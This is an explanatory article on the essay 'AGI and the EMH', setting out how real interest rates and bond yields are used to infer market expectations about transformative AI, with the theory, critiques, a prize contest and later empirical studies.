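# "AGI and the EMH": what real interest rates say about AI timelines

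## The essay, its claim and its reception

*AGI and the EMH* is an essay about using government bond prices to judge when advanced artificial intelligence will arrive. "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever work people can do. "EMH" stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the claim that prices already reflect public information, so nobody can expect to beat the market systematically. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish posted the essay on 10 January 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good. They argued that long-term interest rates, after inflation, would be high if investors expected AI to transform the world within a few decades, whether they expected it to make everyone rich or to kill everyone. Because rates were low, they concluded that either such AI is a long way off or financial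 markets are badly wrong about it.

None of the three was an AI researcher by trade. Their first academic draft, from late 2023, lists Chow at Stanford, Halperin at MIT, and Mazlish at Oxford and its Global Priorities Institute. Halperin, who previously worked as a quantitative analyst at the investment firm AQR, received his doctorate in economics in 2024 and now teaches at the University of Virginia. The authors disclaimed any special technical insight into when transformative AI would arrive. Much of the argument's appeal is that it doesn't need such insight, because it relies on the judgement of investors who have money at stake.

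### The argument

A lender who earns 5% a year while prices rise by 3% gains about 2% a year in purchasing power, which is the real interest rate. Strictly, the real rate is the interest rate minus the inflation people expect. Expectations are hard to observe, so economists tend to distrust long-term real rates. The economist and blogger Tyler Cowen's "Third Law" states that all propositions about real interest rates are wrong, and the authors cheerfully admitted to breaking it.

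Chow and colleagues avoided having to estimate expected inflation by using inflation-linked bonds, called TIPS in the United States. Payments on these bonds rise with consumer prices, so the yield, the annual return a buyer earns by holding the bond to maturity, is already close to a real interest rate. The measure is flawed because part of the yield compensates buyers for risk or for the difficulty of selling a thinly traded bond, and they did not try to remove those parts.

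A 30-year bond matters for AI forecasting because its price depends on what buyers think the next 30 years will be like. "AGI and the EMH" relies on a modest version of the efficient market hypothesis, in which any given price is the best available guess but "almost certainly wrong". It argues that nobody can tell from public information whether a price is too high or too low, because anyone who could would trade on that knowledge until the price moved.

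"AGI and the EMH" concerns transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. It uses "aligned" narrowly, for AI that brings explosive economic growth, and "unaligned" for AI that causes human extinction. People have little reason to save today if they expect to be far richer in twenty years, and no reason if they expect to be dead by then. In either case, savings become scarce and borrowers must offer higher interest to attract them. (Economists express this in the Ramsey rule, r = ρ + σg, which the next section explains.) The two prospects would not move AI companies' share prices in the same direction, since hopes of aligned AI could raise them and fear of extinction would lower them.

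The second premise, that long-term real rates were low, is a matter of record. The US 30-year real rate was below zero as late as March 2022, averaged 0.7% over the year and ended it at 1.6%. In autumn 2021 the British government sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real rate of -2.4%, which over fifty years reduces a pound to about 30 pence of purchasing power. Buyers who accept such terms do not seem to expect either abundance or extinction in their lifetimes. "AGI and the EMH" reports similarly low or negative rates on the longest bonds of other rich countries.

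The US 30-year real rate rose by two percentage points within 2022, from -0.4% to 1.6%. Chow and colleagues considered whether investors had begun to expect AI, but thought inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy were much likelier causes. They are surely right, but this means that events unrelated to AI can move the rate by two points in a year. Their own model associates a rise of only about three points with an influential forecast that put the median arrival of transformative AI around 2040, which is a reason not to read these figures too finely.

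From the two premises the authors drew a choice between two conclusions:

- **Longer timelines.** Investors are right, and transformative AI is unlikely within the next 30 to 50 years. ("AI timelines" are estimates of when such AI will arrive, usually given as probabilities by date.)
- **Market inefficiency.** Investors are badly underestimating how soon it will come. Anyone who knows better can then profit by betting that real rates will rise, or can borrow cheaply now and spend the money on good causes, AI safety among them.

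The authors leaned towards the first. They called market efficiency a reasonable starting assumption and answered "Probably!" to the question of whether readers should revise their timelines in light of the bond market.

A third possibility is that expectations of transformative AI would not raise real rates, but the essay's summary states that "every mainstream economic model" yields high rates whether the AI is aligned or unaligned. Much of the later economic debate has been about whether that claim is true.

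### How strong a claim

The essay is subtitled "markets are not expecting aligned or unaligned AI in the next 30 years", but its text is more careful. Chow and colleagues described their argument as the "best existing outside view evidence on AI timelines" and, in the same sentence, as only one model among several that a forecaster should weigh. An outside view predicts an event from general regularities, while an inside view relies on a detailed account of how the event would come about. The leading inside view at the time came from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who estimated how much computation the human brain performs and projected when computers would match it. Outside views of transformative AI are hard to find because nothing quite like it has happened before, and Chow and colleagues offered one based on the bond market.

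"AGI and the EMH" makes a stronger claim about short timelines than about long ones. It says markets were "decisively rejecting" timelines of ten years or less, but over 30 to 50 years it claims only that investors did not see a high probability of transformative AI. A moderate probability would have little effect on rates. In the essay's model, a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2043 would add just half a percentage point to the 30-year rate, a quarter of the amount it moved in 2022 for other reasons. If the theory holds, low rates are therefore strong evidence that investors did not expect upheaval by the early 2030s, but weak evidence about whether they saw a 10% chance of it within twenty years.

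### The contest

Some economists read the essay as soon as it came out. Cowen reprinted its summary that month on his blog, Marginal Revolution, under the heading *Do markets expect unaligned AGI risk?* (2023). He called the authors three of his favourite thinkers and was pleased that they had written a companion piece on his Third Law.

The essay's formal recognition came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that funds work on AI risk and has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. In *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) invited essays on either the probability that someone develops AGI by 1 January 2043 or the probability of an existential catastrophe from loss of control over an AGI, supposing that AGI arrives by 2070. The contest opened on 10 March 2023, two months after the essay appeared, but work first published since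 the previous September was eligible. The organisers described the contest as a successor to an abandoned competition run by the Future Fund, the charitable fund attached to the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Chow and colleagues had taken their benchmark year of 2043 from the same fund, so their essay fitted the first question well.

Open Philanthropy (2023) disclosed on its contest page that the judges were its own employees and that their estimates of the chance of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%. Two thirds of the marks were for considerations that changed a judge's beliefs, and one third for clarifying the concepts involved.

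Open Philanthropy received 135 submissions to the contest. *AGI and the EMH* won one of two first prizes of $50,000, which Schukraft (2023) announced on 29 September 2023 in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. The other went to an essay by Quintin Pope on whether human evolution gives reason to expect a sudden leap in AI capabilities. Schukraft added that the judges did not endorse every argument and conclusion in the winning entries, and that they sometimes liked a crisp case for a conclusion they rejected. He gave the description "best recent challenge" to the foundation's views on AI to a forecasting tournament on existential risk, whose organisers received a separate $75,000.

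When a reader later asked how far the contest had changed minds, Schukraft replied that the foundation held no single view, and that even for the judges he would not interpret the entries as "moving our views a ton". That is a modest result for a contest that gave most of its marks for changing beliefs. Schukraft said it was unsurprising that the winners were more sceptical of AI risk than the judges, because the judges had looked for the best challenges to their own worldview. The prize shows that informed readers who disagreed with the essay thought it worth answering, but not that they changed their timelines because of it.

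### AGI is not transformative AI

The contest and the essay also concerned different events. Schukraft and Favaloro used AGI to mean something like AI that people can quickly and affordably train for "nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less". "AGI and the EMH" is about the consequences of AI. Its later academic draft defines aligned transformative AI as technology that causes world output to grow by more than 30% a year, which would double the world economy in under three years, and unaligned AI as technology that causes human extinction.

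AGI in the contest's sense and transformative AI in the essay's sense could each arrive without the other. A company could build a system in 2038 that does nearly every job at the same cost as a human, while regulation and shortages of chips and robots hold world growth to 6% for the following decade. AGI would then have arrived before the contest's deadline, but transformative AI would not. Real rates would rise somewhat if the theory is right, but much less than they would with 30% growth. Conversely, an AI could in principle cause a catastrophe without being cheap or versatile. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, pointed out that a system that designs a weapon capable of ending human life needs to do so only once, so its running costs don't matter.

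The organisers knew that the term was imprecise, and a footnote to their definition welcomed entries on transformative AI and other related concepts, so the essay was not off topic. The 2023 draft also argued that AI able to perform every cognitive task would plausibly accelerate growth so quickly that the choice of definition makes no difference. But this is an economic forecast, and many economists doubt it. Halperin discussed bottlenecks to AI-driven growth, and the gap between strong test scores and limited economic effects, on the podcast *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk.

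Low real interest rates on bonds are evidence against explosive growth or extinction before the bonds mature. They are evidence against AGI by 2043 only to the extent that AGI would quickly cause one or the other.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, in another entry in the contest, read the question strictly. They took it to require AI that companies have already deployed at scale by 2043, so expensive superhuman AI, or cheap AI with uneven abilities, would not count. They multiplied the probabilities of ten successive steps, from inventing the right algorithms to avoiding wars and depressions, and arrived at a probability of 0.4%. AGI in this strict sense is much closer to what a bond yield could reflect, though they based their estimate on engineering and politics, not on the market.

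### From forum post to working paper

Chow and colleagues had excused the essay's statistical informality with the acronym TIABPNAJA, "this is a blog post not a journal article". By November 2023 they had begun to turn it into a journal article. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), a draft marked "Preliminary", set out the theory for three families of economic models and added new evidence, including professional forecasters' inflation expectations for 89 countries. Its conclusion was gentler than the essay's claim about what markets were not expecting. Chow and colleagues now recommended real interest rates as "a promising framework for forecasting AI timelines".

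In December 2024 the authors replaced "asset pricing" in the paper's title, making it *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*. The new abstract kept the double claim about growth and extinction but gave more prominence to the cross-country data, which the authors presented as contradicting other recent findings. Marginal Revolution discussed the paper again the next month in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), which included Nicholas Decker's objection that AI might bring goods so much better than today's that a dollar will buy more satisfaction in the future than now, leading people to save more rather than less.

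Maresca (2025) built on the paper in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* by adding a competitive motive for saving. If households that are wealthy when transformative AI arrives end up controlling more of its labour, people have a reason to accumulate wealth beforehand. The model still produces substantially higher interest rates before transformative AI arrives. Halperin has continued to argue the case publicly, including in *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March 2026 for the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University. He discussed why interest rates did not yet reflect Silicon Valley's expectations of growth.

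More than three years after the forum post, the text was still a working paper. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), a study of bond yields around the release of new AI models, cites a June 2026 version in its July 2026 revision and names no journal. It also reports that the appendix to that version now lists exceptions to the claim about "every mainstream economic model". In these models, investors can expect faster growth from AI while real rates stay flat or even fall. They include models with short-sighted consumers and models in which the variety of goods keeps increasing, the latter being close to Decker's objection.

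## The theory: why expecting growth or extinction would raise interest rates

### The Ramsey rule

Someone who lends a dollar for a year gives up what it would buy today in exchange for what the repaid loan will buy next year. She may value the later spending less because she is impatient or might not live to enjoy it, and economists combine both reasons in a discount rate, ρ (rho). She may also be richer by then, and an extra dollar means less to a rich person than to a poor one. If she expects her consumption to grow at a rate g, an extra dollar loses value to her at a rate of σg, where σ (sigma) measures how quickly that value falls as her consumption rises. Doubling her consumption halves the value of an extra dollar if σ = 1 and cuts it to a quarter if σ = 2.

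She is willing to lend when the real interest rate, r, makes up for both losses:

r = ρ + σg

This is the Ramsey rule. If everyone is like her, the market rate has to settle at this level, because at a lower rate everybody would want to borrow and nobody would want to lend. Chow and colleagues set σ at 1 and ρ at 1%, so growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. Real rates in their data never rose above 5%.

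Extinction risk enters the formula through ρ. In the essay's example, humanity has a 50% chance of dying out next year, and incomes otherwise stay the same. A person who borrows $10 has an even chance of never having to repay it, so she gains by borrowing at any interest rate below 100%. At 100%, she would owe $20 and be indifferent to borrowing. By the same reasoning, a 1% yearly chance of extinction adds about one percentage point to the rate.

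So far the rule assumes that people know how fast the economy will grow. When they don't, the rate depends on the average value of an extra dollar across all the futures they think possible. Poor futures weigh more in that average, because a dollar is worth more in them. In their 2023 draft, Chow and colleagues give the formula for the case in which growth follows a bell-shaped distribution with variance V. In the essay's notation (the draft uses σ for the inverse), it is:

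r = ρ + σg − ½σ²V

The last term represents precautionary saving, the money people put aside in case things go badly. News about AI could therefore lower interest rates if it made the future much more uncertain without raising expected growth by much.

### The essay's model

To turn AI timelines into an interest rate, Chow and colleagues smoothed Ajeya Cotra's forecast into a 2% chance of transformative AI each year until 2030, 3% a year through 2036 and 4% a year through 2052. They assume that when it arrives, there is a 15% chance that humanity dies out and an 85% chance that growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year. The model's 30-year real rate is 5.9% with Cotra's timelines, compared with 2.8% if no one expects transformative AI.

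The split between good and bad outcomes hardly affects the 30-year rate, which rises only from 5.8% to 6.3% as the chance of misalignment goes from 0 to 100%. Some arithmetic that is not in the essay shows why. Suppose a bond makes a single payment in 30 years. If humanity has died out by then, the payment is worth nothing. If 30% growth began in the tenth year, people are more than a hundred times richer than they would otherwise have been, and at σ = 1 the payment is worth less than 1% as much to them. A buyer today is therefore paying almost entirely for the futures in which transformative AI has not arrived. If those futures have probability P, the bond's price falls to roughly P times what it was, and its annual yield rises by about −ln(P)/30.

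This shortcut comes close to the essay's own results:

| Timeline | Chance of no transformative AI within 30 years | Rise in 30-year rate, shortcut | Rise in 30-year rate, essay's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% by 2043 | 70% | 1.2 points | 1.1 points |
| Cotra | 36% | 3.4 points | 3.1 points |
| 50% within ten years | 12.5% | 6.9 points | 6.5 points |
| 50% within five years | 1.6% | 13.9 points | 13.0 points |

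In the last two rows, the yearly chance stays the same after the first ten or five years. The shortcut gives slightly high results because a boom that begins in year 28 leaves the bond with much of its value. If transformative AI is always fatal, the bond keeps none of its value, and with annual compounding the shortcut gives the same 6.3% as the model.

The size of the boom therefore makes little difference once it is large. Growth of 30% would already make the bond nearly worthless, so growth of 60% could not reduce its value much further. A modest boom that everyone was sure of could raise the rate as much as a chance of an enormous one. Under the plain Ramsey rule, certain growth of 5% a year would raise the rate by 3.2 points, about as much as Cotra's timelines do.

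By the same arithmetic, a 30% chance of transformative AI within 30 years adds only about 1.2 points. The model's rate is too high by the same amount, since it gives 2.8% with no AI and the actual rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues replied that simple models of this kind are known to give rates that are too high, that adding precautionary saving would lower them, and that the difference AI makes is the informative number. This is fair, but using the difference requires knowing what the rate would have been without AI, and the model misses that by 1.2 points. An error of this size could easily mask the effect of a 30% chance within 30 years, but not that of a 50% chance within ten years, which would raise the model's rate to 9.3%.

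### Growth that leaves money valuable

Under the Ramsey rule, expected growth raises real interest rates only if it makes an extra dollar less valuable in the future, and there are at least two ways this could fail.

Expected growth might not raise interest rates if AI creates new things to buy. A rich person in 1900 could buy more carriages than she could use, but no antibiotics at any price. Had she known antibiotics were coming, she might have saved a great deal. In their 2023 draft, Chow and colleagues credit Philip Trammell, an economist who works on long-run growth, with showing that a stream of new goods can keep extra consumption valuable however rich people become. In that case, the prospect of aligned AI would leave real rates unchanged. Nicholas Decker's objection, which Marginal Revolution published, implies that rates would even fall.

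The other possibility is that people care about how their spending compares with everyone else's. In the extreme case, where satisfaction depends only on the gap between a person's consumption and the average, a boom that lifts everyone equally gives nobody a reason to save less. Chow and colleagues answer that preferences are unlikely to be so purely competitive, and that any weight people put on their own consumption would bring back some of the effect. (If people instead compare their consumption with their own past, the usual result holds, and faster growth raises the rate.)

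Neither objection applies to extinction, because new goods are useless to people who have died. "AGI and the EMH" presents this as a limit on how much the objections weaken its argument, but they still weaken it a lot for a typical forecaster. Under Cotra's timelines and a 15% chance of misalignment, the probability of extinction within 30 years is a little under 10%. If aligned AI had no effect on rates, that risk alone would raise them by about a third of a percentage point rather than three points, which would be too small to detect in bond yields. The objections therefore remove most of the argument for someone who mainly expects abundance, but none of it for someone who thinks AI will almost certainly kill everyone.

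### Uncertainty, and disasters that leave survivors

Precautionary saving can also have a large effect. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) estimated from technology companies' AI spending that investors expect long-term growth of about 7% a year, with substantial risk. By the Ramsey rule with σ = 1, raising growth from 2% to 7% should add five percentage points to the real rate. Their model has the same preference for smooth consumption but a stronger dislike of risk, and in it the safe rate rises by only about half a point. Most of the effect is on the equity premium, the extra return that shares offer over safe bonds, which rises by about three points.

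When Chow and colleagues included a 20% chance that the economy stagnates by 2053, Cotra's timelines still raised the 30-year rate by 2.1 percentage points. But stagnation is mild compared with what some people fear from AI. A government bond that kept paying would be very valuable in a disaster that ruined most people without killing them, so fear of such a disaster would make investors want more bonds and push yields down. Chow and colleagues acknowledged that disasters short of extinction are thought to lower real rates, but their model doesn't include them. In it, AI either makes people rich or kills them all. An investor who expected AI to bring war or mass impoverishment could therefore still buy long-term bonds.

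### Would people facing doom borrow?

Some readers doubted that expecting the world to end would lead people to run up debts. They argued that a person who fears extinction should plan for the futures in which she survives and still has debts to pay. A card player in a losing position similarly plays as if the next card might save her, because otherwise her choices make no difference.

The Ramsey rule already weights those futures by their probability. The card player's reasoning leaves out that people can enjoy money they spend today even if the world later ends, but can enjoy their savings only if it survives. For the argument to hold, people need only pay less into their pensions, not borrow lavishly, and studies collected by Chow and colleagues suggest that people do save less when they expect to die sooner. The reply is weaker if people believe that money could buy them safety in a crisis,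 because fear would then be a reason to save.

### Unequal gains

The essay's model has a single typical investor. In reality, the gains from AI might go to a few people, leaving everyone else with at least as much reason to save as before. Chow and colleagues replied that asset prices roughly reflect investors' wishes in proportion to their wealth, so the wishes of the newly rich would dominate. They also argued that growth of 30% a year across the whole economy could not happen without benefiting most people.

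The first reply is in tension with a later draft by Chow and colleagues, which considers an economy where people cannot fully insure themselves against personal misfortune. The interest rate then depends on the "marginal saver", the person who most wants to save, who need not be rich. In the standard version, uninsured risk lowers the rate by a fixed amount and doesn't change how the rate responds to growth. But that version assumes that people's personal risks are unrelated to how the economy as a whole is doing, which would be false if the technology that speeds up growth also destroys jobs.

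Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has built two models of this problem, with opposite results. In the 2025 model, households compete for control of the AI labour that will replace their own, and a parameter λ (lambda) sets how much a household's wealth affects its share. At λ = 0, every household gets the same share, and the model becomes a version of Chow and colleagues' model without extinction. At λ = 1, a household that is 10% richer gets 10% more AI labour.

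Maresca found that this contest raises rates a lot. With Cotra's timelines, the one-year real rate rises from about 3% at λ = 0 to 9.9% at λ = 1. With forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus, which put more weight on the next few years, it reaches 16.3% at λ = 1. The thirty-year rate rises from 7.2% with Cotra's timelines, and from 5.7% with the Metaculus forecasts, to a little over 12% in both cases. Making wealth count for still more adds comparatively little.

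In this model, interest rates rise even though everyone is desperate to save, because only capital, such as machines and buildings, counts towards a household's share of AI labour. Bonds do not count, so anyone who lends money gives up the chance of a larger share and demands high interest in return, even as the extra machines reduce the return on capital. If bonds counted too, they would carry the same advantage as capital, and by the model's logic the rush to save would push both returns down. Households also save around 80% of output at first, which Maresca concedes is extreme. Because they all start with the same wealth and save the same amount, they end up with equal shares, so no household loses out when AI takes over.

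In the 2026 model, people do lose. According to the abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, growth rises from 2% to 11%, the safe interest rate falls to near zero, and the equity premium rises from 6% to over 20%. Yields fall slightly at every maturity, even if companies adopt AI very quickly. Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets, but other people determine the price of safe bonds, and those people may miss out on the capital gains or find that their labour is worth less. Their consumption can fall while the economy booms. The Ramsey rule still applies, but to their consumption. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, a worker who expects her consumption to shrink by 1% a year will lend at a real rate of zero.

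So whether expected growth raises or lowers interest rates depends on who determines the price of bonds and whether AI makes them richer. Everyone is the same and gains in the 2025 model, but in the 2026 model the winners and the bondholders are different people. For that to last, something must stop the winners from borrowing on a huge scale, since anyone who expected a fortune would borrow at a rate near zero and so drive the rate up. Limits on borrowing, or the risk of losing everything if the AI boom fails, could do this. Both are plausible, so the result is another exception to the essay's claim about mainstream models. As with new goods, the objection applies only to growth, because extinction would kill the owners of AI companies as well as their former employees.

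Under the Ramsey rule, people who expect to be richer save less, but in practice wealthy households tend to save a larger share of what they have. Andrews and Farboodi cite work by the economist Ricardo Caballero in which profits from AI flow to such households, and their savings grow faster than borrowers can use them. The resulting savings glut lowers interest rates. In Caballero (2026), *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, however, the real rate rises during the boom, while companies compete for money to invest, and ends up lower only once they have installed the new capital. The savings glut is thus a better reason to expect low rates after an AI boom than in the years when investors first see one coming.

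### Why not share prices?

Chow and colleagues rejected share prices as a gauge of whether investors expect transformative AI, chiefly because hopes of abundance would raise prices while fear of extinction would lower them. An investor who took both possibilities seriously might pay no more for AI shares than one who had considered neither.

Even if AGI goes well, shareholders may not receive the profits. In their 2023 draft, Chow and colleagues noted that OpenAI had capped its investors' profits, that other laboratories might promise to give away any windfall, and that a government might seize a company with such powerful technology. The public may also be unable to buy shares in the company that succeeds.

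Their last reason follows from the Ramsey rule. A share is worth its future dividends, discounted at the interest rate. If dividends grow at the rate g forever and risk is ignored, the price is the next dividend divided by r − g. Substituting the Ramsey rule for r makes the divisor ρ + (σ − 1)g. If σ is above 1, faster growth increases the divisor and lowers the share price, because the higher interest rate outweighs the higher dividends. If σ is below 1, faster growth raises the price, and at exactly 1 the two effects cancel out. (The draft states this condition backwards, though its numerical example is right.) Economists disagree about whether σ is above or below 1, so they cannot say whether news of an AI boom should raise or lower the average share price.

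Later work supports their caution. *Interest Rates and Equity Valuations* separates movements in real rates into those that come from expected growth, risk and pure discounting, and finds that only the last kind passes fully into share prices. Changes from growth or risk have little effect on valuations, or move them the opposite way. High prices for AI shares could even be a sign of fear. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, a paper that AI agents wrote except for its preface, models investors who pay high prices for AI shares as insurance, because the shares would do well if AI took away their livelihoods.

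## The data: interest rates, growth forecasts and AI model releases

Historical data give some support to the idea that expected growth raises real interest rates, but only for ordinary rates of growth. Studies of how bond yields respond to AI news are more directly relevant, and their findings are harder to reconcile with the essay.

### Real rates and the growth that followed

In their essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish plotted the yield on inflation-linked bonds against average economic growth over the following 10, 15 or 20 years. They used data for the US from 1999, the UK from 1985 and, for the 10-year comparison only, Canada from 1991 and Australia from 1995. Higher real yields tended to precede faster growth. A line fitted to the data gives a forecast of 2.6% annual growth over the next decade for the US, where the 10-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and 0.7% for the UK,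 where it was -0.2%. They warned that this was taking the data "far too seriously".

"AGI and the EMH" acknowledges that the points on its graphs are not independent, since growth from 2000 to 2010, for example, shares nine years with growth from 2001 to 2011. Without the overlaps, the 10-year graph contains about ten separate decades, from four countries whose economies tend to rise and fall together. The 20-year graph contains one separate period each for the US and the UK. The paper also acknowledges that other slow changes, such as ageing populations, could have moved both real rates and growth.

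The essay adds a larger sample of 39 countries going back to 1954, but it compares interest rates and growth without subtracting inflation from either. Inflation raises both, so they could move together even if real growth had no effect on rates. Chow and colleagues considered this much weaker evidence.

### What forecasters expected

The theory concerns expected rather than actual growth, so for their 2023 draft Chow and colleagues used ten-year forecasts of growth and inflation from Consensus Economics, a firm that surveys professional forecasters. Where a country issues inflation-linked bonds, they used the yield on those as the real rate. For a much larger group of countries, they subtracted forecast inflation from the yield on ordinary ten-year bonds.

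A government that might default has to pay more to borrow, and this extra cost can be mistaken for a high real rate. To remove it, Chow and colleagues used the prices of credit default swaps, contracts that insure a bondholder against default. Their method seems to remove too much. If insurance costs 1% a year and bondholders would recover 60% of their money after a default, the implied chance of default is about 2.5% a year, but the expected loss is only 1%. In their draft, they subtract the full 2.5 points from the yield. They report that subtracting the insurance price instead gives significant results in the same direction, so the problem probably affects the size of the estimates more than their sign.

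In every regression, higher expected growth went with higher real rates. The coefficients run from about 0.2 to 1 and average 0.53, so each extra percentage point of forecast growth goes with a real rate roughly half a point higher. This coefficient is σ in the Ramsey rule, and the essay's model sets it at 1. Even at σ = 0.5, a bond payment would lose nine tenths of its value to people if AI made them a hundred times richer.

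A bigger concern is that growth forecasts explain little of the variation in real rates. They account for 1% to 10% of the variation in changes in real rates. For levels, they account for over 20% with inflation-linked bonds but only 1% with the broader measure. Chow and colleagues concede that the Ramsey rule is unlikely to explain real rates fully. They hope that growth of 30% a year would outweigh all other influences, which is plausible, but no country in these samples had expected growth anywhere near that.

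The draft also leaves out abrupt revisions of growth forecasts, the observations in the data that most resemble news of transformative AI. To limit noise, Chow and colleagues dropped cases where the growth forecast changed by more than half a percentage point between surveys, or the real rate by more than three points. They report that the coefficients keep their sign, and mostly stay significant, when these cases are included. The essay suggested studying China and the fast-growing economies of East Asia, where growth varied more, but reliable real rates are hard to find there.

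None of this shows that growth expectations cause rates to rise. Chow and colleagues planned to test that using announcements of new patents, which might raise expected growth for reasons unrelated to interest rates. The 2023 draft lists the results of that test as "In progress".

Several earlier studies had found a weak or even negative link between growth and real rates. Chow and colleagues blame poor measurement, especially estimating expected inflation from past inflation. In September 2023, for example, US inflation was 3.7% and falling. Extrapolation would have given 3.7% for the following year, while professional forecasters expected 2.7%, so the calculated real rate would have been one percentage point too low. Default risk also distorts very old data. Measured real rates jumped during the Napoleonic Wars, probably because lenders feared they would not be repaid.

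The Ramsey effect should appear only over longer periods. Over a few years, high real rates can go with low growth, because growth slows when a central bank raises interest rates to fight inflation. According to Andrews and Farboodi, the June 2026 version of the paper still finds a positive relationship, and the contrary studies used shorter-term rates, different measures of inflation, or both.

### Saving and the fear of death

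Evidence on extinction is much scarcer, since nobody has a reliable record of how the risk has changed. Chow and colleagues instead use studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. In another experiment there, people who learned that they had been too pessimistic about their life expectancy invested more in crops and livestock. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

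These studies support the idea that people invest less in a future they don't expect to see. They aren't direct evidence about interest rates, because one person's illness doesn't affect those rates. They may also understate the effect of extinction, because someone who expects to die young can still save for her children.

Surveys about nuclear war deal with something closer to a shared threat. The essay reports that Americans who thought nuclear war more likely saved less, but the 2023 draft reports that they saved more. The essay appears to be right, because Bruce Russett and Joel Slemrod's 1993 study of the question is titled *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*. Lower saving agrees with the theory, although a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. The essay also warns that such studies have severe limitations for this purpose.

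### Bond yields around AI releases

Isaiah Andrews, an economist at MIT, and Maryam Farboodi of Cornell looked more directly at what bond yields do when investors learn something about AI. They ran an event study, which tests whether prices move unusually around a set of dated events. They used 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model, from the original ChatGPT to GPT-5.2.

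Treasury yields fell around these releases, by an average of more than ten basis points (0.1 percentage points) at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later. Yields on inflation-linked bonds fell too. The decline typically began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, possibly because labs often give outsiders early access to a model.

To catch such leaks, Andrews and Farboodi used windows of 15 or 30 trading days on either side of each release, but these windows overlap. There were 16 release dates in 2025 alone, so an average trading day that year fell within nearly four of the wider windows. Their regression divides each day's movement among the overlapping releases, but this works fully only if all releases have the same effect.

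Andrews and Farboodi then separated good news about AI progress from bad, using a Metaculus question about when the first general AI system will appear. The median forecast moved earlier around the time of 17 of the releases and later around the time of the other 13.

They tested whether chance could explain the results in two main ways. First, they replaced the real release dates with random dates from the same year, 5,000 times. Second, they kept the release dates but shifted the bond data forwards or backwards in time, which allows for labs timing their releases in response to one another. The table shows the resulting p-values, the probability of seeing changes at least this large if releases had no effect. These are corrected for the number of bonds tested, because testing more bonds makes a fluke more likely.

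| Releases | Random dates, 15 days | Random dates, 30 days | Shifted data, 15 days | Shifted data, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 where forecasts moved earlier | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 where forecasts moved later | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence is fairly strong for the shorter window and for good news, and weak elsewhere. A significant result in one group and an insignificant one in the other doesn't prove that the groups differ, but Andrews and Farboodi also ranked the releases by how far the Metaculus forecast moved and compared this with the change in yields. In the 15-day window, yields tended to fall more when the forecast moved further towards an earlier date (corrected p = 0.003). In the 30-day window, the relationship was not statistically significant (p = 0.441).

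Leaving out any one release date, including the one four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, gives similar results. Leaving out certain pairs or trios of dates removes the statistical significance but doesn't change the direction. The first published results, as MIT Sloan reported, covered only 15 release dates in 2023 and 2024, and the good-news releases of 2025 point the same way. Neither the S&P 500 nor the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia responded clearly, which is surprising if these releases were important news, although share prices are so volatile that a modest effect would be easy to miss.

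### The wrong direction

The fall in long-term government bond yields after model releases is hard to explain under either of the two simplest accounts of what investors believe. If investors paid no attention to transformative AI, yields should not react to the releases. If investors were gradually coming to expect it, and the essay's theory were right, yields should rise on news of faster progress.

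Andrews and Farboodi calculated what investors would have to believe under a standard model with one typical investor. With σ at 2, each release would have lowered either expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome (extinction, or an age of plenty in which bonds no longer matter) by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, these add up to 1.5 points of growth or 2.9 points of probability.

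The totals are hard to believe. For the yearly probability of an extreme outcome to fall by 2.9 points, it must have started at 2.9% or higher, which would have added about 2.9 points to real rates. But the 30-year real rate ended 2022 at 1.6%, so everything else in the Ramsey rule would have had to add up to -1.3% or less. Investors would also have had to become less hopeful, or less afraid, mostly when forecasters began to expect AGI sooner. Andrews and Farboodi themselves call the estimates surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible.

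They found another reason to doubt that extreme outcomes are the whole explanation. Extinction would make ordinary and inflation-linked bonds equally worthless, so a change in its probability should change both prices by the same percentage. But long-term ordinary bonds gained more than inflation-linked ones, which suggests that investors also came to expect lower inflation.

In models by Maresca and Caballero, AI enriches people other than those who price safe bonds or creates a glut of savings. Either could explain falling yields without pessimism about growth. Precautionary saving could too, but the estimates conflict. Greater uncertainty about long-run growth should lower interest rates more at longer horizons, but Andrews and Farboodi found a similar fall at every horizon beyond ten years. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* (2026), a note from the asset manager PIMCO, does cite precautionary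 saving. It estimates that about half the fall in long-term yields came from a lower term premium, the extra return investors demand for tying up money in long bonds.

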